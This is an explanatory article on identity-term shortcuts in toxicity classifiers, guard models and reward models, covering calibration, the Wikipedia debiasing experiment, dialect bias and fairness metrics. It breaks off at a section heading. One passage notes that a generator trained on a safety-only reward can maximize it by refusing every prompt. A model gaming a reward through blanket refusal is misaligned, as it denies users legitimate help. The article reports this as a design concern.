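# Identity-term shortcuts in safety classifiers that filter and reward AI outputs

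## How classifiers filter and reward the text that AI systems produce

A safety classifier is a model that scores text for toxicity or for breach of a content policy. News sites and social platforms first used these classifiers to moderate user comments. Developers of language models have since applied them to machine-written text and to the web pages used to train language models. A classifier's mistakes can therefore affect what a language model learns from, what it tends to write, and which of its answers reach a user. One long-documented mistake is the identity-term shortcut, in which a classifier counts the name of a group ("gay", "Muslim", "Black woman") as evidence of harm when the name has no bearing on the correct label.

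### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A typical safety classifier takes a text, from a single sentence to a whole document, and returns a score between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every text that scores above it. The response to a flagged text, such as deletion, a refusal message, or human review, is a separate decision.

A classifier's score is easy to misread. Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, was for years the standard tool for measuring toxicity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. A score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 means that the classifier is more certain the comment is toxic, not that the comment is nastier. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, treated the score as a calibrated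 probability that the text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reject that reading because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a data set that was half toxic, and hardly any real stream of text has that balance.

Suppose the scores are accurate on the balanced set, where half the texts are toxic. A score of 0.7 then multiplies the odds of toxicity by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. In a stream where 1 text in 100 is toxic, a text with that score has roughly a 2.3% chance of being toxic, not 70%.

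At any threshold, the classifier can flag an acceptable text (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a miss). The false positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful texts that it does not flag. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the miss rate.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured both rates on about 1,400 texts from seven public safety test sets, roughly half of them labeled harmful in those sets. Hu asked several general-purpose language models whether to flag each text. Two of the models erred in opposite directions. The table gives their average rates as counts per 100 texts.

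| Model | Acceptable, flagged (false positives) | Acceptable, passed | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, passed (misses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85 | 15 | 92 | 8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10 | 90 | 46 | 54 |

OLMo has the higher overall accuracy (68% against 54%), yet it lets more than half of the harmful texts through. And a balanced test set flatters a classifier's flags. If only 1 text in 100 were harmful and OLMo's rates carried over, then among 10,000 texts it would flag about 46 harmful ones and about 970 acceptable ones, so some nineteen flags in twenty would be wrong. Hu combines these considerations in an expected cost,

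$$R = (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR} + \pi\lambda\,\mathrm{Miss},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of harmful texts and $\lambda$ is how many times worse a miss is than a false positive. By this measure OLMo is the cheapest of the models when harmful texts are rare, at 5% or fewer, and the errors weigh the same. All these figures are averages over every kind of text. Hu does not break them down by the group a text mentions, and a modest average can hide a much higher false positive rate for some groups.

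### Three kinds of scorer

The oldest kind of classifier in current use is the toxicity classifier trained on online comments. Jigsaw's Perspective, launched in 2017, grew out of a collaboration with the Wikimedia Foundation. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. It scores text for toxicity and for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. Jigsaw also helped others build similar models. According to its *Research* page, it based a public competition on about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites.

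Welbl and colleagues built one such model by training BERT, a small language model from Google, on Civil Comments to predict what fraction of annotators had called each comment toxic. If three in ten had, the target was 0.3. The model reached 96.8% accuracy on comments held back from training. That accuracy may not carry over to text generated by a language model, because, as they point out, such text is outside the classifier's training domain.

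A guard model, a newer kind of classifier, is a language model that its developer has trained further to label another model's prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Its input contains much more than the text it labels. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) says that the input to Alibaba's guard model also includes a task description, a safety policy, a list of harm categories, the conversation so far and the required output format. The guard then writes a label and a category. Anyone who wants a score can compare the probabilities that the guard assigns to "safe" and "unsafe", as Hu did.

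The best-known classifier families differ greatly in size and training data. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists 13,997 training examples for Meta's first Llama Guard (2023) and 10,500 for Google's ShieldGemma. The figure for Qwen3Guard is 1.19 million. Where labels were missing, the Qwen Team had several of its own language models vote on them, and checked this method against a small hand-labelled sample.

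Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for texts whose status depends on the context or the policy. An operator can count these texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), which amounts to choosing between two thresholds. Neither mode is better in general. The Qwen Team reports F1 scores, which are out of 100 and penalise both false flags and misses. On prompts from the Aegis test set, the largest Qwen3Guard scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation test set, whose labellers drew the line between safe and unsafe in a different place, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode.

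Guard models disagree with each other for much the same reason. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three of them on about 308,000 sentences from the web and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Qwen3Guard reached 0.60 with MD-Judge, an academic guard model, but only 0.30 with Llama Guard 3, whose categories come from Meta's usage policy and emphasize privacy and intellectual property. A narrow policy also leads guard models to miss harmful text. On Hu's texts, excluding one test set about everyday morality, four guard models had lower false positive rates than the general-purpose models did on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful texts and ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2%.

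The third kind, the reward model, begins with comparisons. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. The developer takes an existing language model, replaces the layer that predicts the next piece of text with one that outputs a single number $r$, and trains it so that the preferred answers get the higher numbers. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

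$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the formula predicts that annotators will choose A about 73% of the time. If the rewards are equal, it predicts 50%. When the annotator chose B, training raises $r(B)$ and lowers $r(A)$, and the changes are larger if the formula had given A a higher probability. Over many thousands of comparisons, the reward comes to reflect whatever features of an answer correlate with being chosen, and the data don't include the annotators' reasons.

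The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, so a reward model trained this way has no natural threshold. It ranks answers to the same prompt, whereas a toxicity classifier or guard model classifies each text on its own.

In practice, the boundary between reward models and safety classifiers is loose. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and a smaller one for safety, which was trained on pairs of answers that experts had compared for safety violations. The Chinese company DeepSeek also used two, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by a language model instead of people. The safety model is effectively a safety classifier, because it was trained on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled "safe"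 or "unsafe".

### Where the scorer touches the generator

Developers can apply a classifier at four points in the life of a generative system. The earliest is before training, when they can use it to remove pages from the very large web collections that language models learn from. Welbl and colleagues filtered C4, a public web collection, by Perspective score at three thresholds. Removing every document that scored above 0.2 left 85% of the collection, a threshold of 0.1 left 57%, and 0.05 left 22%. Only about 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more, the cut-off researchers commonly use for "toxic", so that cut-off would have kept nearly everything the strictest filter removed.

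*Apertus* (2025), the report on an openly documented multilingual model, describes a toxicity filter with a threshold based on rank. The developers trained a classifier for each language and dropped the 5% of documents with the highest scores. This rule removes 5% of the documents in each language, no matter how toxic they are overall.

The classifier can also act while the generator is writing. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. In Plug and Play Language Models, a small classifier estimates toxicity from the generator's internal state. The method shifts that state at each step toward lower predicted toxicity while keeping the generator's probabilities close to their original values. This makes some words less likely without blocking any text, and the user sees no sign of it.

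Classifiers can block text after a model has finished writing it or while the model is still writing. Google lets developers who build on its Gemini models set a blocking threshold for each of four categories (harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content). Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* also describes core protections that nobody can switch off. In an older version of Google's documentation, the filters by default block anything with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe, but in the 2026 version of Google's *Safety settings*, the default for Gemini 2.5 is off. Alibaba's guard also comes in a streaming version that labels each new piece of text as it arrives, so an operator can cut an answer off midway.

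A milder form of filtering selects among several outputs instead of blocking them. Welbl and colleagues generated up to four continuations, stopping at the first one that their BERT classifier scored below 0.01. If none passed, the system returned the one with the lowest score.

Finally, the scorer can supply the reward in training. The generator writes several responses to a prompt, the scorer scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. This pushes the generator toward whatever the scorer rates highly, even when the rating is wrong. Reward models are built for this purpose, but a guard model can also be used. In one experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, a response received a reward of 1 if the guard labelled both its reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. In a second version, the Qwen Team added a reward model for helpfulness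 and a penalty for refusals, because a generator can maximize a reward based only on safety by refusing every prompt.

These uses differ in how long an error lasts. A false positive in an output filter blocks one answer, and the developer can change the threshold the next day. An error in the training data or the reward is trained into the generator and remains there after the developer replaces the classifier.

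### What developers use in 2026

Perspective's last day of service will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February and offers no direct help with migration.

Perspective's influence will outlast the tool itself. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Detoxify, which they call the most used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions. The toxicity filter used for Dolma, the training collection for the OLMo models, was also trained on Jigsaw data.

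Evidence about which safety classifiers developers use is indirect, since it comes mostly from the systems that researchers choose to test. *UniGuard* (2026) presents a new guard model and describes Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 as widely used. *TRACE* covers four generations of Llama Guard along with ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard and NemotronGuard. Hartmann and colleagues also cover OpenAI's moderation service. It is free and has thirteen fixed categories, and OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing the name.

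Developers disclose even less about how they filter training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and training collections. They list Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Yi-Lightning as models whose developers used toxicity classifiers to filter the data. For ten others, including Claude, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, they found no mention of a strategy for removing harmful content. Developers may filter without reporting it, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites several leading developers that have since said publicly that they filter harmful content out of their training data. "Harmful" there can mean weapons knowledge as well as abuse, so these statements do not show how many of them use a toxicity classifier.

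## What an identity-term shortcut is and when a group's name is real evidence

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a toxicity classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely. Neither sentence is rude, and they differ only in the group they name, so the whole gap comes from that name.

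A classifier takes an identity-term shortcut when the term moves the score although, under the stated policy, it does not change the right answer. Write $f(x)$ for the score of a text $x$, $y(x)$ for the label that the policy requires, and $x'$ for the same text with another group's name in place of the original. The classifier takes the shortcut on $x$ if

$$|f(x)-f(x')| > \varepsilon \quad\text{while}\quad y(x)=y(x'),$$

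where $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference the operator will tolerate. The inequality comes from Garg and colleagues, who call a classifier counterfactually fair if no such swap moves its score by more than $\varepsilon$.

The right answer here is the correct one under the policy, which may differ from the annotators' label. The group is the one the text names, whether or not the author belongs to it. The shortcut can change the score without moving it across the threshold, in which case the shortcut exists but doesn't cause any text to be flagged.

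*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses a looser definition, under which a model has unintended bias if it performs better on comments with some identity terms than on comments with others. A model can satisfy one definition but not the other. Garg and colleagues point out that if two terms never occur in the same kinds of sentence, a classifier can be equally accurate on both sets of comments and still fail whenever someone swaps the terms.

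### How a base rate becomes a weight

Suppose a site has 100,000 comments, 10% of them toxic, and a group's name appears in 3% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of the benign ones. The name then appears in 300 toxic comments and 450 benign ones, so a comment containing it has a 300/750 = 40% chance of being toxic, compared with 10% for comments in general.

Naive Bayes, about the simplest classifier that learns from words, turns this into a fixed number. It starts from the odds of toxicity in the whole collection and adds a weight for each word $w$ in the text:

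$$\log\frac{P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{benign}\mid\text{text})}=\log\frac{P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{benign})}+\sum_{w}\log\frac{P(w\mid\text{toxic})}{P(w\mid\text{benign})}$$

The starting value is log(0.1/0.9), or −2.20. The name adds log(0.03/0.005) = log 6, or 1.79. If the other words have zero weight, the total is −0.41, which corresponds to a probability of 40%.

The name adds 1.79 to every sentence it appears in, whatever else the sentence says. These weights add up, so a sentence with two such names reaches 80% and one with three reaches 96%, even with nothing hostile in it. Fortune (2017) reported a finding by the tech site Engadget that Perspective scored "I am a gay black woman" at 87%. Perspective was a neural network and could in principle take context into account, so the arithmetic only illustrates how a score like that can arise.

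### The Wikipedia experiment

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw found imbalances of this kind in 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. They compared how often identity terms appeared in comments that human raters had labelled toxic with how often they appeared in all comments. The last column below is calculated from their figures, assuming that 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in their test set.

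| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Implied toxic share of comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

The skew varies a lot from term to term. "Black" and "atheist" are close to the average, and "bisexual" has roughly one toxic comment out of 38, too few for a classifier to learn much in either direction.

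Dixon and colleagues say early classifiers trained on this data gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score, but they don't report the number. Vasserman, one of Dixon's co-authors, lists scores from a "naively trained" model in the slide deck *Conversation—AI*: 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today", 0.52 for "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation" and 0.46 for "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam".

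To test whether the imbalance was responsible, Dixon and colleagues trained three versions of the same network, ten times each. The baseline version was trained on the talk page comments alone. A "mitigated" version also received 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the skewed terms, enough to bring each term's toxic share down to the average for the collection. They balanced each range of comment length separately, because toxic comments tend to be short. A control version received 4,620 passages picked at random. The researchers assumed the added text was benign instead of labelling it, and in a check of 1,000 passages, 99.5% were.

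In the invented example, the same treatment adds 2,250 benign texts that contain the name. Then 300 of 3,000 mentions are toxic, or 10%, and the name's weight drops from 1.79 to about 0.02.

The test set held 77,000 sentences built from templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [identity]". Dixon and colleagues measured bias by adding up the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The total was 74.13 for the baseline, 77.72 for the control and 52.94 for the mitigated version, which is 29% lower than the baseline. The same total for false negative rates fell from 36.73 for the baseline to 30.73 for the mitigated version. On ordinary comments, the mitigated version separated toxic from benign about as well as the baseline did.

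This is good evidence about the cause because the control rules out the obvious alternative explanations. Both treated versions were trained on the same amount of extra data, in the same encyclopedic style. The benign passages contained different words, and only the version trained on benign uses of the skewed terms improved.

The experiment can't show why the labels were imbalanced. If raters had wrongly marked harmless comments about gay people as toxic, adding benign text would have offset that too. In its account of the episode, Google says an audit found that most comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were labeled toxic, and that the labels were correct. That is hard to reconcile with the published Wikipedia figures, where "gay" is the only identity term for which more than half of the comments were labeled toxic, so Google may be describing a different training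 set. Still, if the audit was right, the network wrongly learned to treat identity terms as signs of toxicity even though the labels were correct.

Over two thirds of the measured bias also remained after the treatment. Vasserman's slides report clear gains on template sentences but mixed results on real comments, with the worst results on short ones. One possible reason is that the added passages came from articles, so a network could learn that "gay" is harmless in encyclopedic prose and still penalize it in comments.

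### Other errors with the same symptom

A classifier can penalize a group even when the text doesn't name it. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined how classifiers treat African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of the dialect understand as harmless, a score of 95%. Sap and colleagues also trained a classifier on about 25,000 labelled tweets. It marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same pattern in classifiers trained on five data sets.

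Some of the problem with dialect comes from the labels. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. Without further information, workers answered "yes" 42.5% of the time. That fell to 33.1% when they saw which dialect the tweet was in, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. A classifier that reproduced the original labels perfectly would reproduce this error, and more data from the same annotators would not help. Biased labels can also combine with other causes. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that a model may learn to link dialect with abuse even from perfect annotations.

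Annotators' prejudice is a separate cause of biased scores from the identity-term shortcut, which can arise from a skewed collection of training examples even when no annotator is prejudiced. Prejudice can lower toxicity scores as well as raise them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarizes a 2022 study by Sap and others in which annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic.

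Slurs differ from neutral group names because a slur is often offensive in itself. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted trigger words into three kinds and measured how strongly each kind correlated with the toxic label in about 86,000 tweets. They then trained a classifier on these tweets and counted its false positives.

| Kind of word | Correlation with the toxic label | False positive rate on tweets with such a word |
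|---|---|---|
| Neutral names of minority groups ("gay", "Muslim") | 0.04 | 10% |
| Slurs and outdated terms, including reclaimed ones | 0.26 | 86% |
| Swear words | 0.67 | 65% |

The 86% is based on very few texts, since the other scores that Zhou and colleagues report imply that at most about fifteen of the 553 test tweets with such words were benign. That scarcity also makes it hard to classify reclaimed slurs such as "queer", which a group's own members use without malice. The classifier has hardly any harmless uses to learn from, and whether a use is harmless often depends on who is speaking, which the text may not reveal.

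Quoted abuse is different because the text does contain hostile words. "Statements like '[identity] are scum' are deeply hurtful" contains an insult and condemns it, and a classifier could get it wrong even if it ignored the group's name. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested classifiers on expert-written replies to hateful posts. Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of the replies as hateful, and GPT-4, then a leading model, flagged 9%.

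The rates also varied by group. GPT-3.5 flagged 14% of the replies about Jewish people, 7% of those about Muslims and 0.4% of those about migrants. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that merely mentioning some identities makes a text more likely to be flagged. They may be right, but the replies about different groups quote different abuse, some of which may be harsher. To isolate the effect of the name, one would have to change only the name in the same reply.

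### When the name does change the answer

The definition is hardest to apply when a hostile sentence breaks the policy only because of whom it names. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of short test sentences for hate speech detectors, counts hostility as hate only if the target is a protected group, such as a religion or an ethnicity. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) lists "I hate [identity]" as hateful and "Artists are parasites to our society" as not hateful. Replacing the artists with a religious group would make the second sentence hateful. Both versions of that sentence are toxic under Jigsaw's definition, which covers anything rude or disrespectful, so the name doesn't change the correct label. A jump in score after the replacement can therefore be correct under a hate speech policy but a shortcut under a toxicity policy.

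Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, provide terms for this difference. For a word $x_i$ and a label $y$, in a given context, they define a probability of necessity (PN) and a probability of sufficiency (PS):

$$\mathrm{PN}=p\big(Y(X_i\neq x_i)\neq y \,\big|\, X_i=x_i,\ Y=y\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PS}=p\big(Y(X_i=x_i)=y \,\big|\, X_i\neq x_i,\ Y\neq y\big)$$

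The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a text with both the word and the label would lose the label if the word were replaced with another that fits. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a text with neither would gain the label if the word were added. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, since "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" is positive whoever made the film. The word "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency because it often decides the label, but only in combination with other words.

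A group's name is mostly irrelevant to whether a sentence violates a toxicity policy, but it can determine whether the sentence violates a hate speech policy. Under a hate speech policy, the label depends on whether the group is protected, not on which protected group it is. If a sentence about Muslims is hate speech, it remains hate speech when "Muslims" is replaced with "Christians", but not when it is replaced with "artists".

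So under a hate speech policy the score should be high only when hostility and a protected target come together. A model that adds up weights can almost manage this. Take a starting value of −3, and let a hostile word and a protected group's name add 2 each. The resulting probabilities are:

| | No protected group named | Protected group named |
|---|---|---|
| No hostile word | 5% | 27% |
| Hostile word | 27% | 73% |

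At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier gets all four cells right. But the group's name alone raises a neutral sentence's score from 5% to 27%, which is a shortcut by the definition above. The shortcut causes no errors until the operator lowers the threshold to 0.2, or until someone writes "Gay people hate queues too". That sentence scores 73% because it contains a hostile word and names a protected group, although it expresses no hostility toward the group.

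Swapping one protected group's name for another can change whether a comment is toxic. "That's so gay" is a familiar insult and "That's so straight" isn't, so a higher toxicity score for "gay" is justified. A joke about money that is harmless when told about Canadians may be antisemitic when told about Jews. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric and warn that forcing equal scores on them can hurt the more vulnerable group. They suggest requiring equal scores mainly for swaps in benign comments, because most of those stay benign whichever group they name. This rule will sometimes fail, because some benign comments, like the joke about Canadians, become toxic when the group is changed.

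Where people disagree about the right answer, the shortcut can still be measured as the part of the classifier's reaction to a term that exceeds the term's effect on human judgment. Van Dorpe, Yang and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for video game chat in *Unveiling Identity Biases in Toxicity Detection*. They combined 46 terms with 22 sentence templates, had four employees of the game company Ubisoft label a sample of the lines, and used a statistical model to extend those labels to the rest. Then they calculated how much each term changed the probability of a toxic label, on a scale from −100 to 100. "Homo" moved the human-based labels by 27.6 and "gay" by 3.9. "Muslim", "Asian" and "Mexican" moved them by less than one point, yet all three had a marked effect on ToxBuster, Ubisoft's own classifier. Four raters from one company are a weak basis for a standard, but the method separates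 warranted sensitivity to a term from excess sensitivity.

### Is a calibrated classifier right to score mentions higher?

The 40% in the invented example is a correct probability, which suggests a defense of the classifier. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Texts that name the group are toxic more often than other texts.
2. A good score equals the probability that a text is toxic, given the evidence.
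3. The group's name is part of the evidence.
4. The rates in the training data also hold where the classifier is in use.
5. If a score is a correct probability, acting on it is not a mistake.

From these it would follow that higher scores for mentions are no error at all.

Whether text that mentions a group is toxic more often than other text depends on the term, the source of the text and how it was collected. On Wikipedia's talk pages, comments containing "gay" were toxic more often than other comments, but comments containing "atheist" were not. The 25,000 tweets that Sap and colleagues used came from a search that began with 1,000 terms from a hate speech database, so the toxicity rates among them are a poor guide to Twitter as a whole.

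Calibration would not favor the shortcut even if a classifier's scores were probabilities. It is reasonable to think they should be, and Jigsaw told the news site VentureBeat that Perspective's scores already were, according to *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading of the scores. Of the 750 comments with the name, 300 are toxic and 450 are benign. One classifier might give all 750 a score of 0.4, while another might use the context to score the toxic ones near 1 and the benign ones near 0. Both are calibrated, but at a threshold of 0.3 the first flags all 450 benign comments and the second flags none.

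The weakest step is the claim that the name is evidence. It is evidence for someone who knows nothing else about the text, but the classifier has the whole text. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows the difference with artificial restaurant reviews in which pizza tends to get praise and sushi complaints. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive review, but the sentiment depends only on the rest of the sentence, so anyone who has read "was disappointing" learns nothing more from the name of the dish. Similarly, the full text of "Some people are gay" is enough to answer the question, so the 40% no longer applies.

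Some comments, such as a group's name and a broken link, contain too little to show whether they are toxic. The base rate is a fair guide for these, but it justifies only a limited increase in the toxicity score. The Wikipedia figures imply that the word "gay" multiplied the odds of toxicity by about 13. In the example from Garg and colleagues, whose classifier also learned from Wikipedia comments, the gap between 98% and 2% is a factor of about 2,400 in the odds. For base rates to account for that gap, the word "straight" would have to cut the odds of toxicity by a factor of nearly 190.

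The rates may not carry over to a new setting either. Eisenstein argues that the frequency of a topic changes easily from one domain to another, while the meanings of words are mostly stable. In a forum for gay people, the name might appear in 20% of toxic comments and 20% of benign ones. The name would then give no information about toxicity, but a classifier trained elsewhere would still add log 6 whenever it appeared.

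Dixon and colleagues point out that the same bias can have quite different effects depending on how a site uses the scores. If the site deletes comments above a threshold, people lose the ability to discuss being gay. If it uses the scores to decide which comments a moderator reads first, comments with "gay" in them may appear sooner while others wait. Even when the probability is correct, a flag can be wrong under the policy, because the policy forbids only abusive comments and a comment can share a word with those without being abusive.

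A higher score for text that names a group is defensible only when the text itself is ambiguous, the setting is like the one the training data came from, and the increase is no larger than the base rate supports.

### Complete and incomplete correlation

How stubborn a shortcut is depends on whether the training data contain exceptions to it. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, call a correlation complete when the misleading cue alone predicts every training label. Suppose every toxic comment in a collection named the group and no benign comment did. "Flag the name" and "flag hostility" would then fit the data equally well. Formally, both rules belong to the set

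$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}=\{f\in\mathcal{F}\mid \mathcal{L}_p(f)\le\varepsilon\},$$

which contains every rule $f$ whose average error $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ on the source of the training data is at most some small $\varepsilon$. More data from that source can't separate the two rules, and neither can a test set drawn from it. Ordinary training tends to settle on the most conspicuous cue, and spotting a name is much easier than judging hostility.

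Lee and colleagues demonstrated the problem with images. They joined a picture of a handwritten digit to a picture of a vehicle, so that in training a zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. On test images that broke this pairing, models trained the ordinary way did no better than chance at telling cars from trucks, and neither did models trained with two methods designed to resist misleading cues. The problem went away when the training data included enough mismatched pairs.

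In real comment collections the correlation is usually incomplete. In the invented example, the rule "flag every mention" would be wrong about 450 of 750 comments and would miss 9,700 toxic ones, so a classifier instead learns the name as one weight among many. Training penalizes that weight for false alarms, but only weakly, because a classifier that flagged all 450 benign mentions and made no other mistake would still be 99.55% accurate. Adding benign mentions, as Dixon and colleagues did, strengthens the penalty. If the correlation were complete, the collection would contain no benign mentions, and they would have to come from another source.

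In parts of an ordinary dataset, certain words can correlate almost perfectly with the toxic label. At least 97% of the test tweets with slurs in the study by Zhou and colleagues were toxic. Rare group names carry a similar risk. The Wikipedia data held only about 26 comments with the word "transgender", and once those are divided by length and topic, some of the resulting groups may contain no harmless comments.

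## How the shortcut is measured

The shortcut barely affects overall accuracy. In the last section's invented example, a classifier that flagged every benign mention of the group was still 99.55% accurate. So researchers either sort test texts by whether they name a group and compare the classifier's errors on the two sets, or change which group a text names and measure how much the score changes.

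One invented filter will serve for most of the measures. Its operator has 12,250 correctly labelled texts and counts the filter's errors at its usual threshold:

| Texts | Benign | Benign, flagged | Harmful | Harmful, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the group's name | 1,000 | 120 | 250 | 25 |
| Without it | 10,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 200 |

The filter is right about 94.7% of these texts.

### Gaps and ratios in error rates

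The filter flags 12% of the benign texts that name the group and 3% of those that don't, a gap of 9 percentage points or a ratio of 4. It misses 10% of the harmful texts that name the group and 20% of those that don't, a gap of 10 points in the other direction. This combination is typical of the shortcut, because a name that raises every score pushes both benign and harmful texts over the threshold. If both error rates were higher for texts that name the group, the more likely explanation would be that those texts are harder to classify.

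Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, used both rates to audit five commercial moderation services. They call a high false positive rate over-moderation and a high miss rate under-moderation.

*Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021), a comparison of 22 fairness measures, points out that a ratio can mislead when both rates are low. Suppose the operator raises the threshold until the filter flags 4 of the 1,000 benign texts with the name and 10 of the 10,000 without it. The ratio of the false positive rates is still 4, but the difference between them is now only three per thousand texts.

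With many groups, the gaps need combining. The bias totals in the Wikipedia experiment are one way to do it. For a list $T$ of identity terms, the formula that Dixon and colleagues used is

$$\text{False positive equality difference}=\sum_{t\in T}\left|\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_t\right|$$

This total grows with the length of the list, so it can compare classifiers only if they are tested on the same terms. Dividing by the number of terms removes the effect of length, but the average can hide a large gap on a single term. If one term in fifty has a gap of 30 points and the rest have none, the average is 0.6 points. The absolute value also drops the sign, so the total doesn't show whether a term raises or lowers scores. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend reporting each group's result separately.

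Small samples make the measured flag rate imprecise. With 1,000 benign texts, the 12% rate is accurate to within about 2 percentage points either way. With 50 texts and 6 flags, the margin would be about 9 points, as large as the gap being measured.

An error-rate gap also doesn't prove that the name is the cause, because the texts that name the group may quote more abuse, as with the replies to hateful posts in the last section. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, a 2019 account of work on a deployed classifier, warns that comparisons of false positive rates leave a lot of room for choice in how the test data are sampled or generated.

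### Why raw flag rates prove little

Some audits skip the labels and compare how often a classifier flags texts about each group. The invented filter flags 345 of the 1,250 texts with the name (27.6%) and 1,100 of the 11,000 without it (10%). Demographic parity, a common fairness criterion, requires these two rates to be equal. But a flag rate depends on the share of harmful texts, $\pi$, as well as on the classifier's errors:

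$$\text{flag rate}=\pi\,(1-\mathrm{Miss})+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

Here $\pi$ is 20% for texts with the name and 9.1% for the others. A flawless classifier would flag those shares and so violate demographic parity by 10.9 points. A classifier with no shortcut, and with a false positive rate of 3% and a miss rate of 20% on both sets, would flag 18.4% of the texts with the name and 10% of the others.

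Real datasets have differences of this size. For *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers label 1.8 million online comments for toxicity and 450,000 of those for the groups mentioned. Overall, 8% of comments were toxic, compared with 13.7% of those that refer to women and 28.4% of those that refer to gay or lesbian people. A classifier that made no mistakes would therefore flag comments that refer to gay or lesbian people about twice as often as comments that refer to women.

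Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, applied demographic parity to four commercial classifiers, mostly on comments from this collection. Their fairness baseline labels texts safe or unsafe at random, so it satisfies demographic parity but is useless as a filter. Their second measure compares texts that a language model judged to portray the group similarly. This removes some of the difference between the sets of texts but doesn't equalize their shares of toxic comments.

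An auditor can hold the share of toxic texts equal by comparing only benign texts, which again gives the false positive rate. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) does this without labelling any texts. It takes tweets in which members of the US House of Representatives mention identities, assumes that politicians don't tweet toxic content, and counts every flag as an error. This avoids the cost of labelling, but the results are only as reliable as the assumption.

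### Comparisons without a threshold

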